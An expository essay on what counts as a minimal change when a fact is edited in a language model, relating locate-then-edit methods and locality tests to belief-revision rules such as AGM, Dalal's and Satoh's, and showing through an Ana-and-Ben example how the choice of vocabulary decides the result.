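# What the smallest change means when a fact is edited in a language model

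## Editing a fact and the rule of changing as little as possible

Model editing, or knowledge editing, alters a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about one fact while its other answers change as little as possible. Editing is useful because facts go out of date, training text contains mistakes, and retraining a large model for each correction would cost far too much. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same goal of minimal change under the name of belief revision. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, observe that all the approaches in that literature try to make minimal changes but differ on what counts as minimal.

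### Language models and the facts in them

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which a model might follow "So long and thanks for" with "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. To write a text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and predicts again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

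The probabilities come from a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, most of them weights. The model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such numbers. Training adjusts them until the network gives high probability to the text in a huge collection of documents, and the network learns facts as a by-product. A network completing "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" will predict better if it gives Virginia Woolf a high probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that training rewards only likely continuations, because no term in the training objective refers to the world. When researchers write that a model "believes" that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, the claim means that the model makes "Charles" and then "Darwin" very probable after the question of who wrote it.

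A neural network uses the same weights to produce many different answers, so a change that corrects one answer can easily disturb others. It has no separate record for each fact that could be replaced on its own, like a card in a library catalogue.

### What an edit does

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii) becomes (Barack Obama, born in, Kenya). Researchers often test with false facts like this one so they can be sure that the new answer came from the edit. From here on, an *edit* is a change to a trained model meant to make it accept one new fact, and a *side effect* is any change, wanted or not, in the model's answers beyond the edited fact.

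Ren and colleagues sort current methods into four kinds. Locate-then-edit methods search for the weights that seem to carry the fact and change them. Meta-learning methods train a second network to produce the weight changes. A third kind adds new parameters beside the old ones, and a fourth leaves the network unchanged and stores the new facts in an external memory, which the system consults when it receives a question. Locate-then-edit has become a major approach, according to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026).

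Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe how it works. The editor first looks for the token and the layer of the network at which an intervention steers the answer most effectively. The token is often the last one in the subject's name. The editor then works out what internal state at that point would produce the new answer, and solves for a change in the weights that yields this state. Behind the procedure stands a general objective with two parts, which the editor minimizes together:

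(error on the new facts) + λ × (change on a sample of other inputs)

The number λ sets how heavily the edit is penalized for disturbing the rest of the model. The sample typically comes from a general source such as Wikipedia, and the "right" answers for it are whatever the model gave before the edit. So the mathematics of the edit includes both a version of "change as little as possible" and somebody's choice of what to protect.

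Editors have good reason to limit other changes to a model, because repeated edits can destroy its abilities. Ren and colleagues applied growing numbers of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that with most weight-editing methods, including ROME and MEND, every score soon fell to near zero. On a model built for reasoning, ROME lowered average benchmark accuracy by 2.74 points after 10 edits and to almost zero after 100. A more recent method, AlphaEdit, did hardly any such damage, so editing the weights does not inevitably cause this collapse. Single edits are also less reliable than they once seemed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a success rate of 38.5 percent, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier work. Much of the gap came from a testing practice that gave the model parts of the correct answer.

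A small change to the model does not guarantee that it has learned the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to change their answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods in the study failed on negated questions like this. The edit had linked her name to the word "English", a shortcut that produces the requested output without teaching the model the fact.

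Some side effects of an edit are desirable. If a model learns that a woman has moved from Paris to Rome, it should also change its answer about the country she lives in. Ren and colleagues therefore score edits on *portability*, which is success on questions whose answers follow from the new fact, and *locality*, which is the absence of change on unrelated questions. They also check that the edit works for the original prompt and for paraphrases of it. The scheme is sensible, but it requires someone to have already sorted the model's other facts into those that follow from the edit and those unrelated to it.

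### Belief revision

Sorting facts in this way is the central difficulty of belief revision. Almeida and Casals (2026) illustrate it in *From Doyle to AGM* with three beliefs: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and John and Pedro are compatriots. Someone who holds all three will infer that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If she then learns that it is in Brazil, she has to give up at least one of the old beliefs, and consistency alone does not determine which.

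Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant theory of such changes, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also counts as believing that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. A fact edit corresponds to *revision*, which adds a new sentence and removes old ones as far as consistency requires.

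Adam Grove worked out an equivalent picture in 1988, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lays out in detail. Instead of sentences, it uses possible worlds, each a complete account of how things might be. A person's beliefs correspond to the set of worlds she has not ruled out, so the more she believes, the smaller the set. New information acts as a constraint on this set. If some of the remaining worlds satisfy the constraint, she keeps those and discards the others. If none does, she has to go back to worlds she had ruled out. Under the principle of minimal change, she should then choose, from the worlds that satisfy the constraint, those closest to her old beliefs. Grove represented closeness as a series of nested spheres around the old beliefs. The revised beliefs correspond to the worlds that satisfy the constraint in the smallest sphere containing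 any such worlds.

The AGM postulates are conditions that any reasonable revision of beliefs should meet. The new sentence must be among the resulting beliefs, and those beliefs must be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the person adds it to them and draws the consequences. Logically equivalent sentences must lead to the same revision, however they are worded. The remaining conditions limit how revising by one sentence can differ from revising by that sentence and a second one together.

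The postulates do not determine which worlds count as closest. Friedman and Halpern explain the relevant theorem, which starts from any ranking of worlds that puts the currently believed ones at the bottom. A rule that picks the lowest-ranked worlds in which the new sentence is true satisfies all the postulates, and every rule that satisfies them arises from such a ranking. The postulates therefore allow rankings that most people would find absurd as well as sensible ones. Almeida and Casals count this among the obstacles to building working systems, since the theory needs an order of preference but offers little help in obtaining it from users, data or experts. Friedman and Halpern also ask what language the beliefs are expressed in, a question that logicians had tended to skip.

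### Editing as belief revision

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) connected model editing to belief revision. Researchers had already required that a model stay logically consistent after an edit. Hase and colleagues argue that this requirement makes editing an instance of belief revision, with all its unsolved problems, twelve of which they list in their preprint.

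One is the problem of many possible worlds. Suppose an editor makes a model accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could then be American, Canadian, or from some third country, so it is unclear what probability the model should give to "American" as the continuation of "Obama's nationality is". The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 to settle such questions by asking which of the candidate worlds is most similar to ours, but in many cases, including this one, nobody has a convincing way to tell. Almost any edit that merely denies something true raises the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, he or she might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer any of them.

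They also note that what a person should conclude from new information depends on her background beliefs, and researchers who score an edited model rarely know what its background beliefs are. Another problem they raise is that an edit comes without context. A person who hears a surprising claim usually knows who made it and why, while the editing method gets only one prompt and one answer.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that at least one setting would have a definite standard for judging edits. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and things from the database Wikidata, and wrote the dependencies between facts into it themselves, so that a person's place of education, for example, made certain occupations more likely. They trained a small language model on the corpus, edited it, and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model, which updates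 every probability in light of the evidence. On the edited prompts, the language model agreed with the Bayesian answer every time, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a further question about the same subject, such as the person's most likely occupation after a change of university, the edited model gave the right answer in 1 percent of cases.

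That is a striking failure, though it comes from a single editing method and a model with only 83 million parameters. Judging an edit this way also requires knowing which facts depend on which. Hase and colleagues could call an answer right because they had decided those dependencies beforehand, but ordinary text doesn't come with a list of them.

The question of what counts as a minimal change arises whether or not a language model has beliefs. Any edit will change some answers and leave others alone, and an editor who calls one edit smaller than another is using a measure of change. The comparison with belief revision may still assume too much, since a model may have no beliefs to revise, and Hase and colleagues take this objection seriously. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people might be imitating many different believers, or it might be closer to a database,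 which need not be consistent.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben each live in either Paris or Rome, and a language model represents both as living in Paris. An edit then changes Ana's city to Rome. It is unclear whether the smallest change keeps Ben in Paris or moves him to Rome so that the two still live in the same city.

Some terms help to state the problem exactly. A *basic proposition* is a statement that a description takes as a starting point, from which its other statements are built. A *vocabulary* is the set of basic propositions that someone has chosen to describe a situation. A *world* is now one complete assignment of true or false to the basic propositions. With the vocabulary "Ana lives in Paris" and "Ben lives in Paris" there are four worlds:

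| Ana lives in | Ben lives in | Same city? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes |
| Paris | Rome | no |
| Rome | Paris | no |
| Rome | Rome | yes |

Before the edit, only the first row is consistent with the model's beliefs. The edit rules out the first two rows, so the model has to adopt the third, adopt the fourth, or leave both open and have no opinion about where Ben lives. The AGM postulates permit all three outcomes. The third row keeps the belief that Ben lives in Paris and gives up the belief that the two share a city, while the fourth does the reverse.

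Most readers will feel that Ben should stay where he is. They are probably imagining two people with separate lives, and might well move him to Rome if he and Ana were a married couple with small children. The example doesn't specify their relationship. Common tests of editing nonetheless count staying as correct. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on edit locality, describe a test in which two men work at the same institute and an edit moves one of them to another. The edited model passes if it still assigns the old institute a higher probability than the new one as the other man's workplace.

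Whether Ben's address is a basic fact or follows from others depends on which propositions we start from. "They live in the same city" follows from Ana's and Ben's addresses, but we could just as well start from "Ana lives in Paris" and "Ana and Ben live in the same city". These two propositions generate the same four worlds, and Ben's address then follows from them.

The choice of starting beliefs can decide the outcome of a revision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. One holds these as two separate beliefs. The other starts from the belief about the party and the belief that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. They agree on everything until they learn that the party will not support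 the subsidy. The first person still expects Ms. Smith to vote in favour, while the second now expects her not to.

A rule for revising beliefs is *representation dependent* if its answer changes when someone describes the same situation in another vocabulary or in other coordinates. The AGM condition about equivalent sentences does not prevent this, because it concerns the phrasing of the new information, whereas the choice of vocabulary affects the measure of closeness. Dalal and Satoh, for example, proposed rules that measure the distance between worlds by the basic propositions on which they differ.

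## Distance measures that count basic propositions

The rules Dalal and Satoh published in 1988 both start from the *difference set*, the set of basic propositions on which two worlds differ. Dalal's rule counts the members of such sets, while Satoh's checks whether one set is contained in another. Both rules depend on the vocabulary, as the example of Ana and Ben shows.

### Dalal's rule

The *Hamming distance* between two worlds is the number of basic propositions that are true in one and false in the other. Dalal's rule takes the worlds in which the new information is true and keeps those at the smallest Hamming distance from the old beliefs. The old beliefs may leave several worlds open, so the distance to a candidate world v runs from whichever of them is nearest:

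d(K, v) = the smallest Hamming distance between v and any world that the old beliefs K leave open

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, presents the same rule as a widening search. The search starts with the worlds that the old beliefs leave open. If the new sentence is false in all of them, the search adds every world reachable by flipping a single basic proposition, and repeats this until the new sentence is true in at least one world. Suppose someone believes both a and b and then learns that they are not both true. One flip reaches the world where only a is true and the world where only b is true. Both fit the new information, so the search stops before reaching the world where both are false, which is two flips away. The person now believes that exactly one of the two is true. Four rival methods that Dalal considers would conclude only that at least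 one of the two is false, and so lose more of what the person believed.

Dalal argues for flipping propositions one at a time and counting all flips equally, because the rule should not favour any one proposition over another. Under a related principle, which Dalal calls fairness, the result should not depend on how things happen to be named. But this equal treatment applies only to the basic propositions. A statement built from these, such as "Ana and Ben live in the same city", is not counted separately.

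The rule uses the vocabulary to compute the order of preference among worlds, which the AGM theory leaves open. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Modelling Belief-Revision Functions at Extended Languages*, count this among its advantages and add that, unlike the other well-known ready-made rules, it satisfies all the AGM postulates. Caridroit, Konieczny and colleagues, in *On Distances Between KD45n Kripke Models and Their Use for Belief Revision*, defend the distance as a reasonable assumption when one knows nothing specific about the application or about how the basic propositions depend on each other.

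### Comparing the changes without counting them

Counting has its own drawback, since it can favor one possibility over another for no clear reason. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all live in Paris, with one basic proposition for each address. We then learn that either Ana has moved to Rome or Ben and Cleo both have. Under Dalal's rule, we conclude that only Ana has moved, because that takes one change instead of two. But if Ben and Cleo are a couple, their joint move is no more surprising than Ana's.

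Satoh's rule compares difference sets by inclusion. It pairs every old world (one that the old beliefs leave open) with every new world (one in which the new information is true). It keeps a new world if at least one of its pairs has a difference set that doesn't strictly contain any other pair's difference set. In the case of the three friends, neither {Ana} nor {Ben, Cleo} contains the other, so the rule leaves open whether Ana alone moved or Ben and Cleo did. It excludes the world in which Ana and Ben moved and Cleo stayed, because {Ana, Ben} contains {Ana}.

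In *Compositional Belief Update*, Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014) derive Satoh's rule differently. They wanted revision by a complex sentence to be a function of revision by its parts, so that someone who learns "A or B" can work out the result from what she would conclude given A and given B. The most natural definition of this kind gives Satoh's rule. The rule violates one of the AGM postulates because inclusion leaves some worlds incomparable, and satisfying all the postulates requires a ranking in which any two worlds can be compared.

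Dalal mentions an engineering case with the same structure. A machine behaves wrongly, and the fault could lie in component b alone or in components c, d and e together. Dalal's rule returns only b, whereas Raymond Reiter's method returns both diagnoses. If the engineer had listed c, d and e as a single module, each diagnosis would have counted as one fault, and Dalal's rule would also have returned both.

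Alexander Borgida and Marianne Winslett proposed two further rules that compare difference sets by inclusion. They differ from Satoh's in how they treat beliefs that leave several worlds open:

| Rule | Compares difference sets by | Measures from |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal | size | all old worlds together |
| Satoh | inclusion | all old worlds together |
| Borgida | inclusion | each old world separately, if the new information conflicts with the old beliefs |
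| Winslett | inclusion | each old world separately, in every case |

When the new information does not conflict with the old beliefs, Borgida's rule simply adds it to them, as do Dalal's and Satoh's. Winslett's does not. Papini (2000), in *Knowledge-base revision*, illustrates the difference with a room in which either the door or the window is open, but not both. Somebody then opens the door. Under Borgida's rule, it follows that the window is closed. Winslett's rule updates each of the two possible old worlds separately. If the door was already open, nothing changes and the window is closed. If the window was open, it stays open, since opening the door changes only the door. The rule therefore leaves the state of the window undecided.

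Both answers can be reasonable, depending on the circumstances. If we had looked into the room and found the door open, we should infer that the window is closed. Logicians call this *revision*, where the world has stayed the same and we learn more about it. They call it *update* when the world itself has changed. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) explains that Satoh's revision and Winslett's update use the same notion of closeness and differ only in whether they apply it to the old worlds together or one at a time. An edit to a language model may be either kind, and the usual triple of subject, relation and object does not show which.

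Satoh's rule and Borgida's give different results only when new information conflicts with what we already believe. Suppose we believe that Ana and Ben live in Paris, and we don't know whether Cleo lives in Paris or Rome. We then learn that Ana lives in Rome and that Ben and Cleo live in the same city. Ben and Cleo could both be in Paris or both in Rome. Satoh's rule compares the changes from all the old possibilities together. The smallest is to change only Ana's address, which works if Cleo was already in Paris, so the rule keeps only the possibility that Ben and Cleo are both in Paris. Borgida's rule compares the changes from each old possibility separately. If Cleo was in Rome, we must change either Ana's and Cleo's addresses or Ana's and Ben's. Neither set contains the other, so Borgida's rule keeps both possibilities, and we no longer believe that Ben lives in Paris.

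If the old beliefs leave only one world possible, the rules of Satoh, Borgida and Winslett all give the same result. The original case of Ana and Ben is an example.

### Where Ben ends up

The model represents Ana and Ben as both living in Paris, and the edit moves Ana to Rome. The table lists the four worlds, their truth values in two vocabularies, and the number of changes from the original world under each vocabulary.

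| World | "Ana in Paris", "Ben in Paris" | Changes | "Ana in Paris", "same city" | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana in Paris, Ben in Paris | true, true | 0 | true, true | 0 |
| Ana in Paris, Ben in Rome | true, false | 1 | true, false | 1 |
| Ana in Rome, Ben in Paris | false, true | 1 | false, false | 2 |
| Ana in Rome, Ben in Rome | false, false | 2 | false, true | 1 |

The edit leaves only the last two rows. If the two addresses are the basic propositions, keeping Ben in Paris takes one change and moving him to Rome takes two, so Dalal's rule keeps him in Paris. Satoh's rule gives the same result, because {Ana in Paris} is a subset of {Ana in Paris, Ben in Paris}.

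If the basic propositions are "Ana in Paris" and "same city", the counts reverse, even though the worlds, the old beliefs and the edit are the same as before. If Ben stays in Paris, both propositions change, because he and Ana no longer share a city. If he moves to Rome, only "Ana in Paris" changes. Under Dalal's rule, Ben now moves to Rome, because that requires one change instead of two. Satoh's rule gives the same result, because {Ana in Paris} is a subset of {Ana in Paris, same city}.

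The result differs again in a third vocabulary, made up of "Ben in Paris" and "same city". Ana's address follows from these two facts. To put her in Rome, we can give up "same city" and keep Ben in Paris, or give up "Ben in Paris" and keep Ana and Ben in the same city. Each option changes one proposition, and neither difference set contains the other, so both rules leave Ben's address open. The AGM postulates permitted three outcomes for Ben, and each is the smallest change in one of these vocabularies.

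This weakens Caridroit and colleagues' defence that counting is a fair assumption for someone who knows nothing about dependencies. Not knowing how Ana's and Ben's lives are connected is no reason to prefer the vocabulary of addresses. "Ana lives in Paris" and "they live in the same city" are as logically independent as the two addresses, since all four combinations of true and false can occur. Someone who counts changed addresses in effect assumes that addresses vary separately, while someone who counts in the other vocabulary assumes that Ben goes where Ana goes. The addresses may well seem more natural. Philosophers have argued about that kind of claim since the 1970s, when David Miller made the same sort of translation with statements about the weather.

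### Syntax and vocabulary

Dalal's rule meets the AGM requirement about logically equivalent sentences and extends it to the old beliefs. The rule gives the same result whether a database stores "a and b" as one entry, a and b as two entries, or all three sentences together. Some of the methods that Dalal criticises give different results for one entry and for two. Phrasing doesn't affect the result of Satoh's rule either, because both rules operate on worlds, and equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds.

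Equivalence, however, is a relation between sentences in one vocabulary. A *translation* is a reversible redescription of the same worlds in another. Write a for "Ana lives in Paris", b for "Ben lives in Paris" and s for "they live in the same city". With only two cities in play, b is true exactly when a and s have the same truth value, so a translation T can keep a and replace b by "a if and only if s". Heyninck, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of The Role of Syntax in Inductive Inference*, use a translation of just this form as their example of one that matches the worlds of two descriptions one to one. The two requirements on a rule ∘, which revises old beliefs K by new information N, are then:

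- *Syntax independence*: if K is equivalent to K′ and N to N′, then K ∘ N is equivalent to K′ ∘ N′.
- *Vocabulary independence*: for every translation T, T(K ∘ N) is equivalent to T(K) ∘ T(N).

Dalal's rule meets the requirement about syntax but not the one about vocabulary. Revising "a and b" by "not a" gives "not a, and b", which translates into "not a, and not s". If we translate before revising, the old beliefs become "a and s", the new information is still "not a", and the rule gives "not a, and s", which contradicts the first result.

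The rule gives the same results under milder translations, such as exchanging the names of two basic propositions or replacing one by its negation, because these leave every Hamming distance unchanged. The distances can change when a translation makes a new basic proposition out of several old ones. In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind call robustness to translation "language independence", distinguish it from syntax independence, and find that the AGM postulates do not guarantee even its most basic non-trivial form. Rules based on the Hamming distance have this basic form, but they are less robust to translation than rules based on the *drastic distance*, which puts every two different worlds equally far apart. The drastic distance leads to full-meet revision. When new information conflicts with the old beliefs, full-meet revision drops every old belief that the new information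 does not imply.

A rule can also be independent of vocabulary while depending on syntax. Heyninck and colleagues study methods for drawing conclusions from defaults such as "birds normally fly". One of them, lexicographic inference, sorts the defaults by priority and prefers worlds that violate fewer of them. Suppose we have two defaults of equal priority, "Ana normally lives in Paris" and "Ben normally lives in Paris", and we learn that Ana lives in Rome. The world where Ben lives in Paris violates one default and the world where he lives in Rome violates both, so we conclude that he lives in Paris. Translating the defaults into another vocabulary doesn't change which worlds violate them, so the conclusion stays the same.

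However, if someone merges the two defaults into one, "Ana and Ben normally both live in Paris", each of the remaining worlds violates one default, and we can conclude nothing about Ben. If we count stated beliefs instead of basic propositions, the choice of vocabulary no longer affects the result, but how someone divides the beliefs into statements does. The two people who disagreed about Ms. Smith's vote on the steel subsidy had divided their beliefs differently.

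### Giving the propositions weights

The problem may be that every basic proposition counts equally. Peppas and Williams developed a family of rules called parametrised difference revision, in which some basic propositions can matter more than others. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) points out that Dalal's rule is a special case. A simple way to express differences in importance is a *weighted Hamming distance*, which gives each basic proposition a positive number and adds up the numbers of those that change.

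Weights are useful when the choice is between changing different propositions. With the vocabulary "Ben in Paris" and "same city", the unweighted rule produced a tie. If "Ben in Paris" has weight 3 and "same city" has weight 1, Ben stays in Paris. If the weights are swapped, he moves.

In the other two vocabularies no positive weights make any difference. Let the weights of a, b and s be w(a), w(b) and w(s). The costs are:

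| Outcome | Basic: a and b | Basic: a and s |
|---|---|---|
| Ben stays in Paris | w(a) | w(a) + w(s) |
| Ben moves to Rome | w(a) + w(b) | w(a) |

If the addresses are the basic propositions, Ben stays in Paris, however small the weight w(b) on his address. But if "same city" replaces his address as a basic proposition, he moves, however small its weight w(s). Someone who uses the second vocabulary and thinks people's addresses should be hard to change can't express that through the weights, because Ben's address isn't one of the basic propositions. The same holds for any measure in which each additional change increases the distance.

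Changing the list of basic propositions can change whether Ben moves, even though changing their weights cannot. Suppose the list contains the two addresses plus "they have the same mayor" and "they use the same metro", both true exactly when Ana and Ben share a city. If Ben stays in Paris after Ana moves, three basic propositions change: her address, the mayor and the metro. If he follows her to Rome, only the two addresses change. By Dalal's count, the smallest change now includes Ben's move to Rome, even though the addresses already determine whether the added propositions are true.

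Aravanis and colleagues (2020) prove that adding propositions unconnected to the original ones doesn't change how Dalal's rule revises beliefs about the original ones. But if each original world has exactly one counterpart in the larger vocabulary, as the mayor and the metro ensure in the example, a modified form of Dalal's rule can reproduce any AGM revision function, given a suitable choice of counterparts. They welcome this result because it widens the use of a simple and convenient rule. It also means that an editor who must change as few basic propositions as possible can still get any result the AGM postulates allow by choosing the propositions.

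The alternative is to assign distances to pairs of worlds directly. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999), in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, study revision on this basis and allow distances that do not depend on basic propositions. They suggest, for example, measuring how likely a person is to mistake one world for another, which may give a different distance in each direction. Translation does not change such distances, because they are assigned to the worlds themselves. However, someone has to supply the distances, and Lehmann and colleagues say they do not aim to recommend particular ones.

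### Leaving unrelated beliefs alone

In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom to supplement the AGM postulates, which do little to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. He divided the basic propositions into groups so that a person's beliefs can be expressed as a separate statement about each group. Suppose she believes that Ana lives in Paris and that at least one of Ben and Cleo does, and has no opinion about Dan. Ana's address forms one group, Ben's and Cleo's another, and Dan's a third. Ben and Cleo have to stay together because no pair of separate statements about them would express what she believes. Parikh proved that every set of beliefs has a unique finest division of this kind. If the new information concerns only some of the groups, his axiom requires the beliefs about the others to remain exactly as they were.

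Dalal's rule satisfies the axiom because Hamming distances add up across groups. The smallest total therefore consists of the smallest change within each group, and a group that does not appear in the new information needs no change. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) states the general result that when both the old beliefs and the new information divide into parts with separate vocabularies, a rule based on the Hamming distance can revise each part on its own and join the results.

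Aravanis and colleagues (2019) prove that Parikh's axiom conflicts with all four of Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's well-known postulates for repeated revision. One of these postulates says that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the outcome should be as if the first had never arrived. Suppose we believe that Ana and Ben live in Paris, then hear that Ana lives in Rome and Ben in Paris, and then that Ben lives in Rome. The last message contradicts the one before it, so under the postulate we should forget the news about Ana and believe again that she lives in Paris. Under Parikh's axiom, with the two addresses as basic propositions, we should still believe she lives in Rome, since the last message concerned only Ben. Parikh's answer seems better, at least in this case, because a correction about Ben is a poor reason to discard what we have learned about Ana.

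Yet the axiom depends on the vocabulary as much as Dalal's rule does. If the basic propositions are the two addresses, the original beliefs divide into one about Ana and one about Ben. The edit concerns only Ana, so the axiom requires that Ben stay in Paris. If the basic propositions are "Ana in Paris" and "same city", the same beliefs divide into one about Ana's address and one about whether she and Ben live in the same city. The edit again concerns only Ana's address, so the axiom requires that they still share a city, and Ben has to move. If the basic propositions are "Ben in Paris" and "same city", Ana's new address involves both, so the axiom doesn't require either belief to be kept.

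Locality tests for edited language models rely on a similar division. A test that counts Ben's move as damage treats his address as outside the part of the model's knowledge that the edit concerns. Parikh's axiom supports this result only if his address was already a basic proposition.

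## What a rule that ignores the vocabulary would have to give up

The choice of vocabulary can determine whether a revision keeps Ben in Paris, moves him to Rome or leaves his address open. Full-meet revision, which keeps only the new information whenever it conflicts with the old beliefs, gives the same result whatever the vocabulary. It is the only rule that does this among those that satisfy the AGM postulates and use only the old beliefs and the new information.

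### Every permutation of the worlds is a translation

A permutation π of the worlds sends each world to some world, possibly itself, and never sends two to the same one. Any such permutation yields a new vocabulary, which replaces each basic proposition p with a proposition p′ that is true in a world w exactly when p is true in π(w). Since π never sends two worlds to the same one, each combination of truth values for the new propositions picks out exactly one world, so the new vocabulary describes the worlds as completely as the old one did.

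One permutation swaps the two worlds in which Ana lives in Rome and leaves the other two alone. It leaves "Ana lives in Paris" unchanged, because that proposition is false in both swapped worlds. It turns "Ben lives in Paris" into "they live in the same city", which is true when both live in Paris and when both live in Rome. This one swap therefore turns the vocabulary in which the edit kept Ben in Paris into the one in which the edit moved him.

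*Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (Haldimann and Beierle, 2022) defines a change of viewpoint as any one-to-one matching between the worlds of two vocabularies of the same size. In its example, two programs run on a computer, and usually both or neither can reach the internet. One engineer describes the situation by whether each program has access. Another describes it by whether the first program has access and whether an odd firewall setting is letting exactly one of them through. Both descriptions distinguish the same four situations, and neither looks contrived.

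With n basic propositions there are 2ⁿ worlds and (2ⁿ)! permutations of them. Very few of these preserve the Hamming distance:

| Basic propositions | Worlds | Permutations | Permutations that preserve Hamming distance | Different Hamming distances on the same worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 48 | 840 |
| 4 | 16 | about 21 trillion | 384 | about 54 billion |

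The 48 permutations in the second row only rename or negate basic propositions. There are eight ways to choose which of the three propositions to negate and six ways to reassign their names. No other permutation preserves distances, because there are only eight places to send a given world and six ways to arrange the three worlds one flip away from it. Those two choices determine where the other four worlds go.

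Dividing 40,320 by 48 gives 840, the number of different Hamming distances that vocabularies of three propositions can define on the same eight worlds. With two propositions there are three, one for each vocabulary in the case of Ana and Ben, and each vocabulary gave a different answer about Ben.

### Equal distances and full-meet revision

Suppose that a distance d is unchanged by every translation, so that d(π(u), π(v)) = d(u, v) for every permutation π. For any two pairs of different worlds, (u, v) and (u′, v′), some permutation sends u to u′ and v to v′, so the two pairs must be equally far apart. Every world is therefore the same distance from every other. We can call that distance 1, and the distance from a world to itself 0.

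This is the drastic distance. For any two worlds, some permutation exchanges them, so the distance between them must be the same in both directions. This rules out Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta's idea that the distance may depend on the direction.

A rule that minimizes the drastic distance has little to work with. If the new information is true in some of the worlds that the old beliefs leave open, those worlds are at distance 0 and the rule keeps them. If it is true in none of them, every world that fits the new information is at distance 1, and the rule keeps them all:

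- K ∘ N = "K and N", if K and N are consistent with each other
- K ∘ N = N, if they are not

Schwind and Inoue (2015), in *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision*, note that full-meet revision satisfies all the AGM postulates, but that many researchers consider it unreasonable because it discards all the old beliefs after a single conflict. One of their examples uses three basic propositions and can be restated with the three friends. Suppose we believe that Ana and Ben live in Paris and Cleo does not, and then learn that Cleo does. Dalal's rule changes only our belief about Cleo. Full-meet revision also leaves us believing that Cleo lives in Paris, but with no opinion about Ana or Ben.

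In the original case, Ana's move to Rome contradicts what the model represented before. The rule therefore keeps both worlds in which she lives in Rome, which leaves open where Ben lives. If the model had also represented who wrote *Hamlet* and the boiling point of water, it would have lost those facts too. Edits to a language model usually create this kind of conflict, because they replace an answer the model already gives.

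The name "full meet" comes from another way of constructing the same rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. To revise by a sentence, a person first withdraws its negation and then adds the sentence. To withdraw the belief that Ana lives in Paris, she looks for the largest parts of her old beliefs that do not imply it. There are two, one containing "Ben lives in Paris" and the other containing "they live in the same city". She cannot keep both, because together they imply that Ana lives in Paris.

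The AGM construction, partial meet, uses a selection function to choose the best of these parts and keeps whatever the chosen ones have in common. Full meet chooses all of them. Here the two parts share little more than "if Ana lives in Paris, so does Ben", which implies nothing about where Ben lives once Ana has moved to Rome. The encyclopedia calls full meet technically useful but says it has "highly unrealistic properties".

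### The same result without a distance

The argument so far assumes that the rule measures distances, but swapping the two Rome worlds leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. The swap leaves the old beliefs unchanged because it doesn't touch the world in which both people live in Paris, and it leaves the edit unchanged because "Ana lives in Rome" is true in both swapped worlds. A rule that ignores the vocabulary therefore receives the same input before and after the swap, so the swap cannot alter its result. This means the rule must keep both worlds or neither. Keeping neither would make the new beliefs inconsistent, so it keeps both.

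The same reasoning works for any number of propositions. When old beliefs and new information conflict, we can shuffle the worlds that fit the new information in any way without moving the worlds that the old beliefs allow. The input therefore doesn't distinguish between the shuffled worlds. The argument requires only that the rule accept the new information, stay consistent and respect every translation.

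Rules for update, which treat each old world separately, lose even more. Suppose we believe that a lamp is on and that either the door or the window is open, but not both. Somebody then opens the door. In the old world where the door was already open, nothing changes. The old world where it was closed conflicts with the news, and an update that respects every translation replaces that world with all the worlds where the door is open, including those where the lamp is off. We therefore stop believing that the lamp is on, even though the news was consistent with our beliefs.

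### Supplying a ranking of the worlds

Some well-known rules respect every translation and still keep unrelated beliefs. They can do this because they start from a ranking of all the worlds by plausibility as well as a set of beliefs, and a translation carries the ranking along with the worlds.

Chandler and Booth (2022), in *Elementary Belief Revision Operators*, study three rules of this kind. All of them adopt the most plausible worlds in which the new information is true, so they agree about what to believe after a single revision. They differ in how they rank the remaining worlds, which matters for later revisions:

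- Natural revision leaves the order of the remaining worlds unchanged.
- Lexicographic revision moves all worlds in which the new information is true ahead of all those in which it is false.
- Restrained revision keeps the old order and uses the new information only to break ties.

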